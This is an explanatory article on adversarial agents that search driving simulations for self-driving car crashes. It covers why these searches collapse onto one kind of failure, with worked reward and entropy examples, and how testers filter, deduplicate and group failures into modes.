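# Mode collapse and the diversity of failures found by adversarial driving agents

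## How an adversarial agent searches for driving failures

An adversarial driving agent is a program that controls other road users in a traffic simulation and learns, by trial and error, to make a self-driving car fail. Engineers use these agents because serious failures are rare in a mature system, and nothing goes wrong in nearly all random simulation runs. A trained agent finds crashes much sooner, but it tends to find one way of causing a crash and repeat it with small variations. Researchers call this mode collapse, and it means that a thousand crashes may expose only one fault.

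The driving policy under test controls the ego vehicle. The adversary is a learned agent that controls other traffic participants and earns reward when the driving policy fails. The simulator models the road and the physics and advances everything one time step at a time. In popular simulators such as SUMO and CARLA, the other vehicles typically follow simple rules or replay recorded trajectories (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*). An adversary takes over some of these road users and reacts to what the ego vehicle does. A scenario is one simulated episode, which includes the road, the starting positions and speeds, and everything the participants then do.

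### The search as a decision problem

Researchers usually describe the search as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts repeatedly and collects rewards. Here the agent is the adversary. The driving policy under test does not learn during the search and is part of the adversary's environment.

The state describes the situation at one time step, typically as positions and velocities. In each state the adversary takes an action, the simulator computes the next state, and the adversary receives a single number as its reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. An episode runs from a starting state until a failure occurs or time runs out. The adversary is trained to find a policy, or rule for choosing its actions, that maximizes its expected total reward over an episode.

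*Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example on a two-lane highway with one adversarial car. The state is eight numbers, the position and velocity of each car in two directions. At each step, the adversary chooses one of five actions: move to the left lane, move to the right lane, speed up, slow down, or carry on. An episode lasts at most 40 steps, so there are 5^40 possible action sequences, about 9 × 10^27, which is too many to try them all.

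The tester decides what the adversary may control. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) lists sensor noise, the braking and acceleration of surrounding vehicles, and the motion of pedestrians. The adversary may also steer surrounding vehicles, either directly or, as in the highway example above, by commanding lane changes. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, treat the system and its environment as fixed, so the adversary can affect the outcome only through disturbances. It cannot change the driving policy, steer the ego vehicle or break the laws of motion. In Humeniuk and colleagues' highway example, it also cannot choose the starting lanes, gaps and speeds, which a separate search varies. Sensor noise changes what the ego vehicle perceives without changing the traffic,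 so a crash that depends on it may call for better sensing rather than better driving decisions.

### The adaptive stress testing reward

Adaptive stress testing is a widely used version of this set-up. It began with aircraft collision avoidance, and *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the full derivation. The aim is to find the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. Likelihood matters because an unrestrained adversary can crash almost anything, for example by making an oncoming car swerve across the centre line at the last moment. A model of ordinary behaviour, built from data or expert judgement, assigns each disturbance a probability. The search then maximises the product of these probabilities over sequences that end in a failure.

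Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, carried the method over to cars with a reward that has three cases:

- If the step reaches a failure, the reward is 0 and the episode ends.
- If time runs out without a failure, the reward is −10,000 − 1,000 × the distance in metres between the car and the nearest pedestrian.
- At every other step, the reward is −log(1 + M), where M measures how far the adversary's action lies from the expected one.

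No reward is above zero, so a failure earns the highest possible reward at any step. The distance term helps early in training, before the adversary has caused any crash, because all misses would otherwise score alike. A miss by 2 metres scores −12,000 and a miss by 8 metres −18,000, so the adversary can learn to bring the pedestrian closer. The crashes that Koren and colleagues found had total penalties of between 1.7 and 161 points, so even the most contrived of them outranks the nearest miss. Among crashes, the one with the least unusual behaviour scores highest.

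M is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures a deviation relative to how much that quantity normally varies. In Koren and colleagues' model, the pedestrian holds course on average. The variance is 0.1 for acceleration in the walking direction and 0.01 for acceleration to the side, so an acceleration of 0.5 m/s² is penalized by about 0.9 points if it is forwards and 1.8 points if it is sideways.

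This step penalty stands in for Lee and colleagues' original term, the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. Logarithms turn a product into a sum, so the original terms add up to exactly the log-probability of the whole sequence. The substitute ranks single actions in the same order but can rank whole sequences differently. Ten steps with M = 1 lose 6.9 points, while one step with M = 10 and nine undisturbed steps lose only 2.4, although the second sequence is far less probable under the bell-shaped (Gaussian) model of the pedestrian. "Most likely failure" therefore only approximately describes what the search finds with this reward.

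Neither version compares a new failure with earlier ones. Lee and colleagues note that once a failure is found, the rest of the search goes toward making that path more likely, which is one cause of mode collapse.

### One episode at a pedestrian crossing

*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes the start of an episode. The car is 35 metres from a crosswalk and travels at 11.20 m/s, about 40 km/h. A pedestrian starts 2 metres away and walks towards the far side at 1 m/s. At constant speeds, the car would arrive after 3.1 seconds, by which time the pedestrian would have walked 3.1 metres. The adversary tries to make them collide with as little unusual behaviour as possible.

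At each step the adversary outputs six numbers. Two are the pedestrian's acceleration, along the road and across it. The other four are errors that the simulator adds to the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity. The simulator moves the pedestrian, the car's tracking software smooths the noisy measurements, and the driving policy under test chooses an acceleration. In this example the policy is the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for following the vehicle ahead at a safe distance, modified to treat the nearest pedestrian on the road as that vehicle. The simulator then moves the car and checks for a collision. If there is none, the adversary receives its penalty for the step and the cycle repeats.

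Koren, Alsaif and colleagues ran three variants with pedestrians walking at 1.4 m/s. When a single pedestrian started 2 metres from the centre of the near lane, the adversary sent the pedestrian into the road and then towards the car. That crash was the pedestrian's fault, so the car's designers had nothing to fix. When the pedestrian started 4 metres out, simply walking on was almost enough to cause a collision, and the best path had a penalty of only 1.7 points. This crash was the car's fault, because its driving policy ignored anyone who had not yet stepped off the kerb. The third variant added a second pedestrian on the opposite side, and the crash was again a pedestrian's fault. Koren and colleagues say they did not try to build a safe driving policy, so these experiments show how the search works but provide little evidence of how hard it is to crash a good policy.

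### Two ways of learning from the reward

Policy-gradient training represents the adversary as a neural network. In Koren, Alsaif and colleagues' version, the network takes the pedestrian's position and velocity relative to the car and outputs the mean of a Gaussian distribution, from which the program draws the next action. The program runs a batch of episodes and estimates the advantage of each action, which is how much more reward followed it than the adversary usually collects from that state. It then adjusts the network to make actions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. Estimates from a limited batch are noisy, and a large adjustment can ruin a working policy, so the variant used here, trust region policy optimization, limits how far the distribution can shift in one update.

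Monte Carlo tree search works without a neural network. It builds a tree of the action sequences tried so far by repeating four steps. It follows promising branches down from the root, adds a new action at the end of the branch, plays out the rest of the episode with random actions, and uses the total reward to update the estimated value of every action along the path. In the first step, it picks the action with the highest Q + c√(log N / n), where Q is the action's estimated value, N is the number of visits to that point in the tree, n is the number of times the search has tried the action there, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for rarely tried actions that shrinks as the search tries them more often. Lee and colleagues' version works even when the simulator's state is hidden, because each action is a seed for the random number generator, and replaying the same seeds from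 the start reproduces the same scenario.

At the crosswalk, policy-gradient training found a more likely crash than tree search did in all three variants. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues also report that it needed less than 1 percent of the simulator steps that tree search used. Their counts support this for two variants, with 800,000 steps against 491 million and 1 million against 1.61 billion, but not for the 4-metre start, with 800,000 against 1.85 million. The tree-search figures are the average of 100 runs multiplied by 100, to allow for the repetitions needed for confidence in the result. A single tree search found the easy crash from the 4-metre start after about 18,500 steps on average, far fewer than the network needed to finish training.

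### Failures, valid failures and failure modes

A failure is a scenario in which the driving policy under test breaks a stated requirement. The requirement is usually that the ego vehicle must not collide with anything, but it can cover more than collisions. For example, *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) reports an adversary that made the ego vehicle stall at intersections or stray from its reference path.

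A valid failure is one that is physically possible and that a competent driver could have avoided. Testers need this narrower term to exclude collisions like the one in which a pedestrian turns and walks into the car. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) changes the reward so that a collision counts as a failure only if the ego vehicle behaved improperly for more than a set share of the time steps. Improper behavior is defined by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules about safe distances and proper reactions. When the adversary was trained on the ordinary reward, the car was most often not at fault in the collisions. With the changed reward, every recorded collision involved some improper driving by the car, and in most collisions the improper driving took up more than a quarter of the episode.

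Humeniuk and colleagues look at the adversary's conduct instead. They discard a collision if the adversary cut in or braked too close to the ego vehicle, or accelerated into it from behind. Their safe distance for two cars in one lane assumes that both can brake at 5 m/s², that the follower reacts within 0.2 seconds, and that 5 metres must remain between them. With both cars at 25 m/s, the required gap is 10 metres. If the adversary cuts in at 20 m/s ahead of an ego vehicle doing 25 m/s, the required gap is 32.5 metres, so a crash is invalid after a cut-in at 20 metres but can count after one at 35 metres. The 0.2-second reaction time is for automated systems, and a human driver would need a larger gap. The adversary receives a bonus of 30 for a valid collision and a penalty for an invalid one that grows with the missing distance. Both tests use rules to infer whether a crash was avoidable,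 and neither checks this by putting a competent driver into the same scenario.

A failure mode is a group of failures that are the same kind under a stated rule, and the choice of rule can considerably change the number of modes. Humeniuk and colleagues grouped failures by comparing the order of events such as cut-ins and braking. This reduced about 200 distinct valid failures of each driving policy to about 12 failure modes. In some, the ego vehicle changed lanes without enough clearance. In others, it did not brake for a slowing car ahead, or it copied the adversary's lane change and hit the adversary from the side.

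Each of these failure modes may need its own repair. Better braking behind a slowing car does not help a policy that changes lanes into occupied space. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues' remedy for the kerb crash at the crosswalk was to extend the car's sensing range beyond the edge of the road, and finding that crash a thousand times would have led to the same repair. Modes and repairs don't correspond one to one, since one defect can produce several kinds of crash, but a tester who has seen only one kind has little chance of finding the other defects.

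Driving policies with the same failure rate can also fail in different ways. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) compares two policies that both failed in 51.43 percent of tests. The Intelligent Driver Model's failures were spread evenly over front, side and rear impacts, while the other policy had a markedly different mix.

The usual aims of a search do not require varied failures. Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* lists three: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. An adversary can achieve either of the first two with a single crash.

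## Why training settles on one kind of crash, and how to notice it

An adversary trained to maximize expected reward gets no extra reward for finding a second kind of crash. If one attack has a slightly higher expected reward than the others, the best policy is to use it every time. Other parts of the training setup, such as a reward for getting close to the ego vehicle, affect which attack the adversary settles on and how quickly it stops using the others.

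### A choice between two attacks

Suppose the adversary has only two attacks. Attack A pays 1.0 and attack B pays 0.9. The adversary picks A with probability p, so its expected reward is

J = 1.0·p + 0.9·(1 − p) = 0.9 + 0.1·p.

A softmax policy keeps a score z for each attack and converts the scores into probabilities, with p = exp(z_A) / (exp(z_A) + exp(z_B)). Training adjusts the scores in the direction that raises J. The gradient of J with respect to z_A is

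0.1·p(1 − p).

This is positive for every p between 0 and 1, so p keeps rising towards 1. The push is 0.025 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when p is 0.99, so the last uses of B disappear slowly. An even split would show the tester both attacks and lower the average reward by 0.05, but J reflects only the lower reward.

One attack can also displace another that is equally good. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show that under a softmax policy the log of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes at the rate p₁a₁ − p₂a₂, where a is the advantage. Each outcome's update is multiplied by its own probability, so a common attack gains probability faster than an equally good rare one. This matters early in training, when most episodes end in a miss. Suppose attacks A and B each earn a reward of 1, a miss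 earns 0, and the policy starts with 2 percent A, 1 percent B and 97 percent misses. If training follows the exact gradient, A has 97 percent of the probability and B has 2 percent by the time misses fall to about 1 percent.

Sinha and colleagues go further and argue that collapse is inevitable even when all rewards are equal. Their formula doesn't support that for a policy that always causes a crash, because both advantages are then zero and only the noise in limited batches of episodes can change p.

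### What an entropy bonus changes

The usual countermeasure is to pay the policy for being random. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability. With two attacks, it is zero if the adversary always makes the same choice and highest at an even split. Adding the entropy to J with a weight τ, called the temperature, moves the optimum to

p/(1 − p) = exp(0.1/τ).

| Temperature τ | Probability of A | Uses of B in 10,000 episodes |
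|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.62 | about 3,800 |
| 0.05 | 0.88 | about 1,200 |
| 0.01 | above 0.999 | fewer than 1 |

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), a paper on language models, proves that this kind of optimum gives every action some probability, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse. At τ = 0.01 that is correct but of little use, since B turns up about once in 22,000 episodes. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same formula. Probability depends exponentially on reward, so when the bonus is weak, a small difference in reward is enough to make the optimum effectively a single solution. They describe collapse in that case as the natural result of optimizing the objective correctly.

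An entropy bonus changes the training objective, and its effect depends on the size of its weight, τ, relative to the gap in reward. Sinha and colleagues say that entropy bonuses make no difference, but their derivation covers only expected reward, without a bonus. They do show that a bonus doesn't guarantee diversity in practice. On a small grid with four equally rewarding regions, a standard algorithm with an entropy bonus still put most of its probability on one region.

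Another common countermeasure is a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) analyses the forward KL form of this penalty, which has a reputation for preserving variety, and finds the same dependence on the reward gap. If two strategies are equally likely under the reference policy, a reward gap of 0.1 and a penalty weight of 0.01 leave the higher-reward strategy with at least 95 percent of the probability.

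A high temperature also leads to more misses. At τ = 0.2, a sequence of actions that misses is 148 times less likely than one that earns 1.0, but if there are 1,000 ways to miss for every way to crash, most episodes will still be misses.

### Why varied actions can produce identical crashes

In driving, the bonus usually applies to the adversary's individual actions, and different actions need not lead to different failures. On the two-lane highway, the adversary has five possible actions at each of 40 steps. If a crash depends on only 20 of those steps, the adversary can do anything in the other 20, so about 95 trillion action sequences that count as different in the entropy calculation end in the same crash.

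The bonus can even reduce the share of a kind of crash that few action sequences cause. Suppose A succeeds with 100 times as many action sequences as B, because B needs exact timing. If the bonus applies to whole sequences, the ratio of A to B becomes 100·exp(0.1/τ), and B's share falls from 38 percent to 0.6 percent at τ = 0.2. An adversary with no randomness can still cause several kinds of crash if it starts from different positions.

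*Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies* (Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden, 2020) uses an entropy bonus of this type. Its adversary drives the lead car on a straight highway and tries to make the car behind run into it. The adversary draws its acceleration from a Gaussian distribution, and the bonus depends only on the width of that distribution, so it rewards a wider spread around one acceleration rather than a second attack. Doubling the width adds only 0.00007, while the ordinary reward is 0.5 per step even at the normal two-second gap.

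### Other causes of collapse

A Gaussian policy has a single peak. If swerving left and swerving right both cause a crash but going straight doesn't, a Gaussian centred between the two mostly goes straight, so training moves it to one side. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues similarly that when a language model cannot represent an even spread over all valid outputs, weak regularization pushes it towards one output that is reliably valid.

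The evidence from driving is less clear. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) replaced their adversary's mixture of Gaussians with a single Gaussian. The variety of crash severities hardly changed, but the share of collisions that a careful and competent driver would have avoided fell from 88.7 percent to nearly half that. Only 25 percent of these avoidable collisions respected every limit on vehicle motion, compared with 97.2 percent with the mixture. Severity here means how hard the careful driver would have had to brake, so the experiment does not show whether a single Gaussian reduces the number of failure modes.

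A distance reward favours whichever attack already comes closest to a collision, even if a small change in timing would turn a wider miss into a different crash. But without the distance term, the search may find no failures at all. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) reports crosswalk scenarios where this happened with both tree search and a neural-network adversary.

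The adversary's data also narrows as it learns. Policy-gradient training uses episodes from the current policy, so once the policy has almost stopped trying an attack, there is little new evidence that the attack works. If B has a probability of 1 in 1,000 per episode and each batch has 200 episodes, 82 percent of batches don't contain B.

A narrow range of starting states makes some attacks far easier than others before training begins. In Koren and Kochenderfer's crosswalk scenario, a pedestrian who starts 4 metres from the centre of the car's lane is hit if the adversary takes the average action at every step, so no other crash from that position can score higher. From 6 metres, the adversary needs unlikely actions to cause a collision.

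Adaptive stress testing penalises unusual behaviour to favour the most likely failure. Koren and colleagues point out that this failure's probability is an upper bound on the probability of every other failure. The bound applies only to single failures, though, and many rarer crashes can together be more probable than the most likely one. Corso and colleagues report that adaptive stress testing tends to find the same types of failure repeatedly, which the preference for likely failures helps to explain. Removing every restraint does not bring variety either. *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that purely adversarial training often ends in obvious and trivial failures.

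### The comparison with generative models

The term "mode collapse" comes from generative adversarial networks, in which a generator makes images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. A collapsed generator produces only a few of the kinds of image in its training data, much as a collapsed adversary produces only a few of the possible kinds of crash.

Collapse in an adversarial driving agent resembles mode collapse in a GAN mostly in its symptom. At its theoretical optimum, a GAN's generator reproduces the full variety of its data, so collapse means that training went wrong. An adversary that gets more reward for some crashes than others, and no bonus for diversity, collapses at its optimum, and a better optimizer only gets it there sooner. The GAN's discriminator also keeps learning and can come to reject an image it sees too often, but the driving policy under test is fixed,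 so the same attack works every time. Finally, a generator's output can be compared with its training data to find missing modes, while nobody has a complete list of a driving policy's failures.

### Collapse within a run, across seeds and across retraining

A search can lose variety within one trained adversary, across adversaries that start from different random seeds, or across rounds in which engineers retrain the driving policy. Variety at one of these levels does not guarantee variety at another.

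Over 100,000 training episodes in Kuutti and colleagues' car-following experiment, the adversaries caused 11,243 collisions, all but 16 of them with a follower that had learned to drive by imitation. Each training run tended to collapse to one kind of attack, but the attacks differed between runs. In one run, the lead car repeatedly sped up and slowed down until the follower came close while accelerating hard, then braked fully. In another, it slowed to a low speed, accelerated to its maximum speed, waited for the follower to approach while accelerating hard, and then braked.

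A second run found a second attack, but both attacks exploited the same flaw. The follower keeps accelerating when it is more than two seconds behind the car ahead, even if that car is braking and the gap is closing quickly. Counting attacks would therefore give two failure modes, although there is only one flaw to repair.

Adversaries trained from different seeds can learn similar attacks. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles in Lane-Change Scenarios*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained a group of adversaries from random initial weights and deliberately left out exploration so that each would settle quickly into a nearby attack. They still had to cluster the results because some adversaries could represent similar scenarios.

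Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *AED*, found a more serious overlap. They trained adversaries with one handcrafted reward and three seeds, and looked for left-lane-change, right-lane-change and rear-end crashes. The three runs together typically found only one or two of these types. Against one highway policy, the handcrafted reward produced no right-lane-change crashes for which the policy was responsible, while a reward aimed at that type produced one in every test episode. The policy therefore had a weakness that an adversary could exploit, but changing the seed wasn't enough to find it.

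Retraining the driving policy should help, because an attack that stops working no longer earns reward. Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2021), in *ARC*, retrained the imitation-trained follower in several ways, then trained five new adversaries against each version. The original follower averaged 800 collisions in 2,500 episodes. One version, retrained against a single fixed adversary, had no collisions, but in ordinary traffic it drove about 21 seconds behind the car ahead. With a penalty for departing from its original driving, the follower overfitted to the single fixed adversary and had 2,490 collisions. With the penalty, it had 1,150 after training against one adversary that kept learning, and 78 in the best case after training against several at once. In that last case it also kept its normal two-second gap. Kuutti and colleagues also warn that an adversary can get stuck repeating its strategy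 while the follower adapts. A new round may therefore reveal no new failure mode, and if it does, the retraining may have created the weakness.

### Signs that a search has collapsed

The most direct sign is a rising duplicate rate, which is the share of failures in each new batch that belong to modes already found. Measuring it requires a rule for deciding which failures are the same. If the first 100 failures contain 15 modes and the next 100 add only one, the rate rises from 85 to 99 percent. Averaging over all 200 failures gives 92 percent, which hides the increase.

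Published figures often measure something slightly different from the share of crashes that are distinct. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) divides the number of distinct crashes by the number of scenarios run, and reports 0.90 for its own method against about 0.5 for two others. The denominator includes scenarios without a crash, so a low score can mean few crashes or many duplicates.

Another sign is a flat curve on a plot of the number of failure modes against the number of episodes. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) tracks distinct collision types this way over 1,600 search steps. Its three runs ended with 12 to 14 types each, from an average of 178 collisions. A flat curve shows that the search has stopped finding new modes under its present settings, but more may exist. The experiments with unconstrained scenarios, which include these runs, found four collision types that the paper's earlier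 experiments had not.

Another warning sign is that training runs with different random seeds all settle on the same attack, though agreement among a few runs proves little. If one run in ten settles on a second attack, five runs will all miss it 59 percent of the time. The runs may also agree because of something they share, such as the handcrafted reward in Qiu and colleagues' experiment.

### When the driving policy has one dominant weakness

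All of these signs can also appear when the search is working properly. If the driving policy has one large weakness and few others, a good search will keep finding the same crash from every seed. To tell whether the search or the driving policy is responsible, the tester can change either one while keeping the other fixed.

Qiu and colleagues' targeted rewards are one example of changing the search. Another is *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020), which tested the same planner among surrounding cars with more and less diverse behaviour. Only the more diverse traffic produced avoidable collisions with the car ahead. If a changed search finds new failure modes, the old one was missing them. Finding none makes a single dominant weakness more plausible, but the changed search may be missing the same failures.

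Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, changed the driving policy instead. They attacked two planners that drive from camera images, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive. For each planner, the search adjusted the steering and acceleration of one adversarial car to minimize a single collision objective. Because a lone optimized attack "tends to rediscover the same failure", they also required the search to spread its attacks over different approach angles and contact times. They did not specify types of attack in advance, but used a geometric rule afterwards to sort the results into six types.

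Attacks on DiffusionDrive were mostly cut-ins and almost never head-on, while attacks on SparseDrive included cut-ins, head-on approaches and braking in front of the ego vehicle. Seyam and colleagues conclude that the concentration on cut-ins reflects a weakness of DiffusionDrive, since the same search produced a wider range of attacks against SparseDrive. Their retraining results also suggest this. Training DiffusionDrive on attacks designed for it cut its collision rate by 18.3 percentage points, but training it on attacks designed for SparseDrive cut the rate by only 6.7 points.

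This is good evidence that the planner influences the mix of attacks, but the proportions are uncertain. The study covers two planners with 50 attacks each, and keeps only the closest attack from each starting scene, which may remove rarer types. The search also ran on simplified copies of the planners, because rendering camera images for every attempt would have been too slow. On ordinary driving data, the copies predicted only 57 percent of SparseDrive's real collisions and 54 percent of DiffusionDrive's. If they miss some types of crash more than others, part of the difference between the planners could come from the copies. When the attacks were run on the real planners, SparseDrive crashed in 32 of the 50 scenes and DiffusionDrive in 26, so the mix includes many attacks that did not work on the real planner.

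A tester who suspects collapse can run the same comparison with an ordinary adversary. The tester trains a new adversary against a second, differently built planner, keeping the reward, starting states, simulation budget and number of seeds the same. If the most common attack changes, the first planner's weaknesses explain at least part of the concentration. If it stays the same, either the search is biased towards that attack or both planners share the weakness, and the tester can only find out which by changing the search.

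The adversary has to be retrained for each planner. Xiao and colleagues kept theirs fixed and tested it against two other planners. A careful driver could still have avoided 87.8 percent of one planner's collisions and 86.0 percent of the other's. The adversary's existing attacks therefore still expose avoidable failures in other planners, but the test doesn't show which attacks a new search would have found.

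## Deciding which failures count as different

The number of failure modes depends on how the tester decides that two failures are the same. Testers usually discard invalid failures, remove near-duplicates and then group the rest. They discard invalid failures first because an adversary that rams the ego vehicle from five directions would otherwise add five failure modes, none of which requires a repair.

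### Discarding invalid failures

A search can produce nothing but invalid failures. *DynNPC* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which an automated search produced 1,109 violations in 240 hours, and manual diagnosis traced all of them to the other vehicles. The paper's own examples of invalid crashes include a car that hits a stopped ego vehicle from behind and one that speeds through a red light into the ego vehicle's path.

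Safe-distance rules are criteria for judging the adversary's driving. Humeniuk and colleagues write theirs in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about measurements over time, such as "at some moment before the collision, the adversary cut in with less than the safe gap". A program checks every recorded collision against these rules. The rule against accelerating behind the ego vehicle has no distance limit and applies to the whole episode, so it can also discard a crash that the ego vehicle caused some time after the adversary accelerated.

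Lu and colleagues build similar limits into the simulation so that fewer invalid crashes happen. The other cars must obey traffic lights and may brake ahead of the ego vehicle only from at least 30 metres away. Compared with four other search methods, this increased the share of violations caused by the ego vehicle by 125 percent on average and uncovered at least 40 percent more distinct patterns of such violations. But when both cars are travelling at 25 m/s, the 30-metre minimum is three times the gap that Humeniuk and colleagues require, so it rules out some crashes that they would count as valid.

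The alternative is to ask whether a competent driver would have avoided the crash. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, forbids collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Under the regulation, a collision is preventable if a simulated skilled and attentive human driver would have avoided it, according to *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024). Xiao and colleagues take their careful and competent driver from the same regulation. Simulating a driver tests avoidability more directly than a safe-distance rule does, but the result depends strongly on the driver model, according to *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023). Testers should therefore choose the model before they see the failures.

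*Teach-to-Crash* uses a test that needs no second simulation. It examines the last two seconds before impact and labels a collision avoidable if, at any sampled moment, the ego vehicle had 5 metres of free space to the side or enough clear road ahead to stop. The stopping distance in metres is v²/(2 × 6.5) + 1.5, where v is the speed in m/s.

At high speed, the two-second window can cause avoidable crashes to be labelled unavoidable. At 60 mph, the formula requires 56.8 metres, but a car approaching a stationary vehicle is only 53.6 metres away two seconds before impact. If there is no room to swerve, the test labels the crash unavoidable even if the obstacle was visible for ten seconds. At 48 mph, the car needs 36.9 metres and has 42.9, so the same crash counts as avoidable. When the ego vehicle's target speed fell from 60 to 48 mph, the avoidable share of the method's collisions rose from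 40 to 80 percent. The window may explain part of that rise, although the share for a genetic search in the same study stayed at about 31 percent.

The simulator causes some failures. The tests in *DriveFuzz* (2022) exposed three bugs in the CARLA simulator. In one case, the ego vehicle hit a building because CARLA did not properly apply the vehicle's steering commands. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes running each failing scenario in three simulators and keeping only failures that occur in all of them. The paper calls these failures valid, but a reckless adversary can cause the same unavoidable crash in all three, so testers still need to check whether each crash was avoidable.

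### Removing near-duplicates

Two near-duplicate failures may differ only in a slightly later lane change or a few centimetres of starting position. Humeniuk and colleagues describe each valid failure by the relative positions and speeds of the two cars over the last eight steps before the collision, with three numbers per step. They count two failures as duplicates if their 24-number vectors are closer than a set threshold. They chose the threshold using about 100 scenarios that they had selected by hand as similar or distinct.

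An episode can last 40 steps, so this comparison ignores most of a long episode. If two crashes end in the same way after different manoeuvres, the program can delete one of them before the grouping step compares those manoeuvres. A tester who wants to keep both can also require duplicates to match in their earlier manoeuvres.

For each collision, *scenoRITA* (2021) records the ego vehicle's location, speed and heading at the moment of impact, the side that was hit, and the other road user's type, size, speed and heading. It then uses the DBSCAN clustering algorithm to group failures that are close together in this eight-feature space. This removed 25 percent of all violations, which included speeding and hard braking, as duplicates, but only 6 percent of collisions. Location may partly explain the lower collision figure, because the same crash at two junctions can count as two failures.

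Another method compares the scenarios' inputs. *Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) counts two violations of the same type as distinct if at least a set percentage of their adjustable fields differ. This is easy to compute, but two scenarios can differ in many fields unrelated to the violation.

*Teach-to-Crash* has a looser rule, also based on inputs. Each scenario specifies a position and a target speed for two cars at six points in time, and the program rounds speeds down to bands of 10 mph. Any remaining difference makes a new "failure cluster", so changing one target speed from 29 to 30 mph creates one. With eight positions and seven speed bands, there are about 9.5 × 10²⁰ possible clusters, so a run of 450 scenarios will rarely produce the same one twice unless the generator repeats itself exactly.

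### Grouping by what happened

The simplest way to group failures is by collision geometry, which separates front, side and rear impacts, perhaps with ranges of angle or speed. This needs data only from the moment of impact, but it leaves out how the cars got there. If the ego vehicle hits the car ahead, the geometry can be the same whether that car had just cut in or had been braking in the lane for several seconds.

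Clustering algorithms can group failures without predefined types, but their settings influence how many groups they find. *Corner Case Generation and Analysis for Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) uses k-means to sort generated failures into types. With k-means, the user chooses the number of groups in advance, so that number is not evidence of how many failure modes exist. The paper also uses DBSCAN to pick out unusual failures from collections that may be mostly similar rear-end collisions.

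Trajectory distance compares whole recordings, and the result depends on how it treats time. Dynamic time warping, a common method, stretches one recording to match another. *BehAVExplor* (2023) notes that this can give a distance of zero between a slow drive and a fast one. The paper instead sorts each second of the ego vehicle's behaviour into one of ten states. To compare two sequences of states, it counts the positions at which they differ, adds the difference in length, and divides by the longer length. For the sequences 1-1-2-2-3-3 and 1-2-3, time warping gives zero, while the new measure gives (2 + 3)/6 = 0.83, above the paper's threshold of 0.4 for new behaviour. However, the same mistake at two speeds may now count as two behaviours.

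A failure can be described as a sequence of manoeuvres, such as a cut-in followed by braking. This description leaves out small differences in position and is easier for an engineer to interpret. However, the tester has to choose which manoeuvres to include, and failures that differ only in something not on that list will count as the same.

The standard ISO 34502 provides a fixed set of categories. As Reimann, Bray and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios*, explain, its traffic scenarios for highways combine three factors:

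- The road section is the main roadway, a merge zone or a departure zone.
- The ego vehicle keeps its lane or changes lanes.
- The other vehicle cuts in, cuts out, drives dangerously fast behind the ego vehicle or drives dangerously slowly in front of it.

This gives 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 categories. Reimann and colleagues wrote each one as a temporal-logic formula, so a program can assign recordings to categories. Each formula also requires the scenario to start safely. Without that condition, a recording that began with the cars already too close could match most categories.

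Because the list exists before the search begins, the tester can see which categories are still empty. But the categories describe what the traffic did, on the assumption that the other vehicle creates the danger. A crash in which the ego vehicle changes lanes into a car holding its speed alongside does not clearly fit any of them. The categories are also broad. Humeniuk and colleagues tested only on the main roadway, which has eight of the 24 categories, and still found about 12 clusters.

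People can take more into account than any of these formulas. In *BehAVExplor*, researchers sorted violations by hand according to what the ego vehicle did and why. They were testing Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, and one of their groups consists of collisions in which Apollo treated a slow vehicle as stationary. On a straight four-lane road, a search method called AV-Fuzzer found more violations per run than random testing (29.8 against 15.6), but its violations fell into fewer groups (3.6 against 4.4).

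Manual sorting is slow. Checking each scenario for *scenoRITA* took 1.5 to 2 minutes. At that rate, 1,000 failures would take 25 to 33 hours. Two people may also sort the same failures differently, so it helps to have a second person sort a sample without knowing which search found each failure.

The averages below come from different systems, so they do not show which search is better, but they do show how much the counting rule matters. The first figure for Humeniuk and colleagues already excludes duplicates.

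| Source | What makes two failures different | Failures before | Failures or groups after |
|---|---|---|---|
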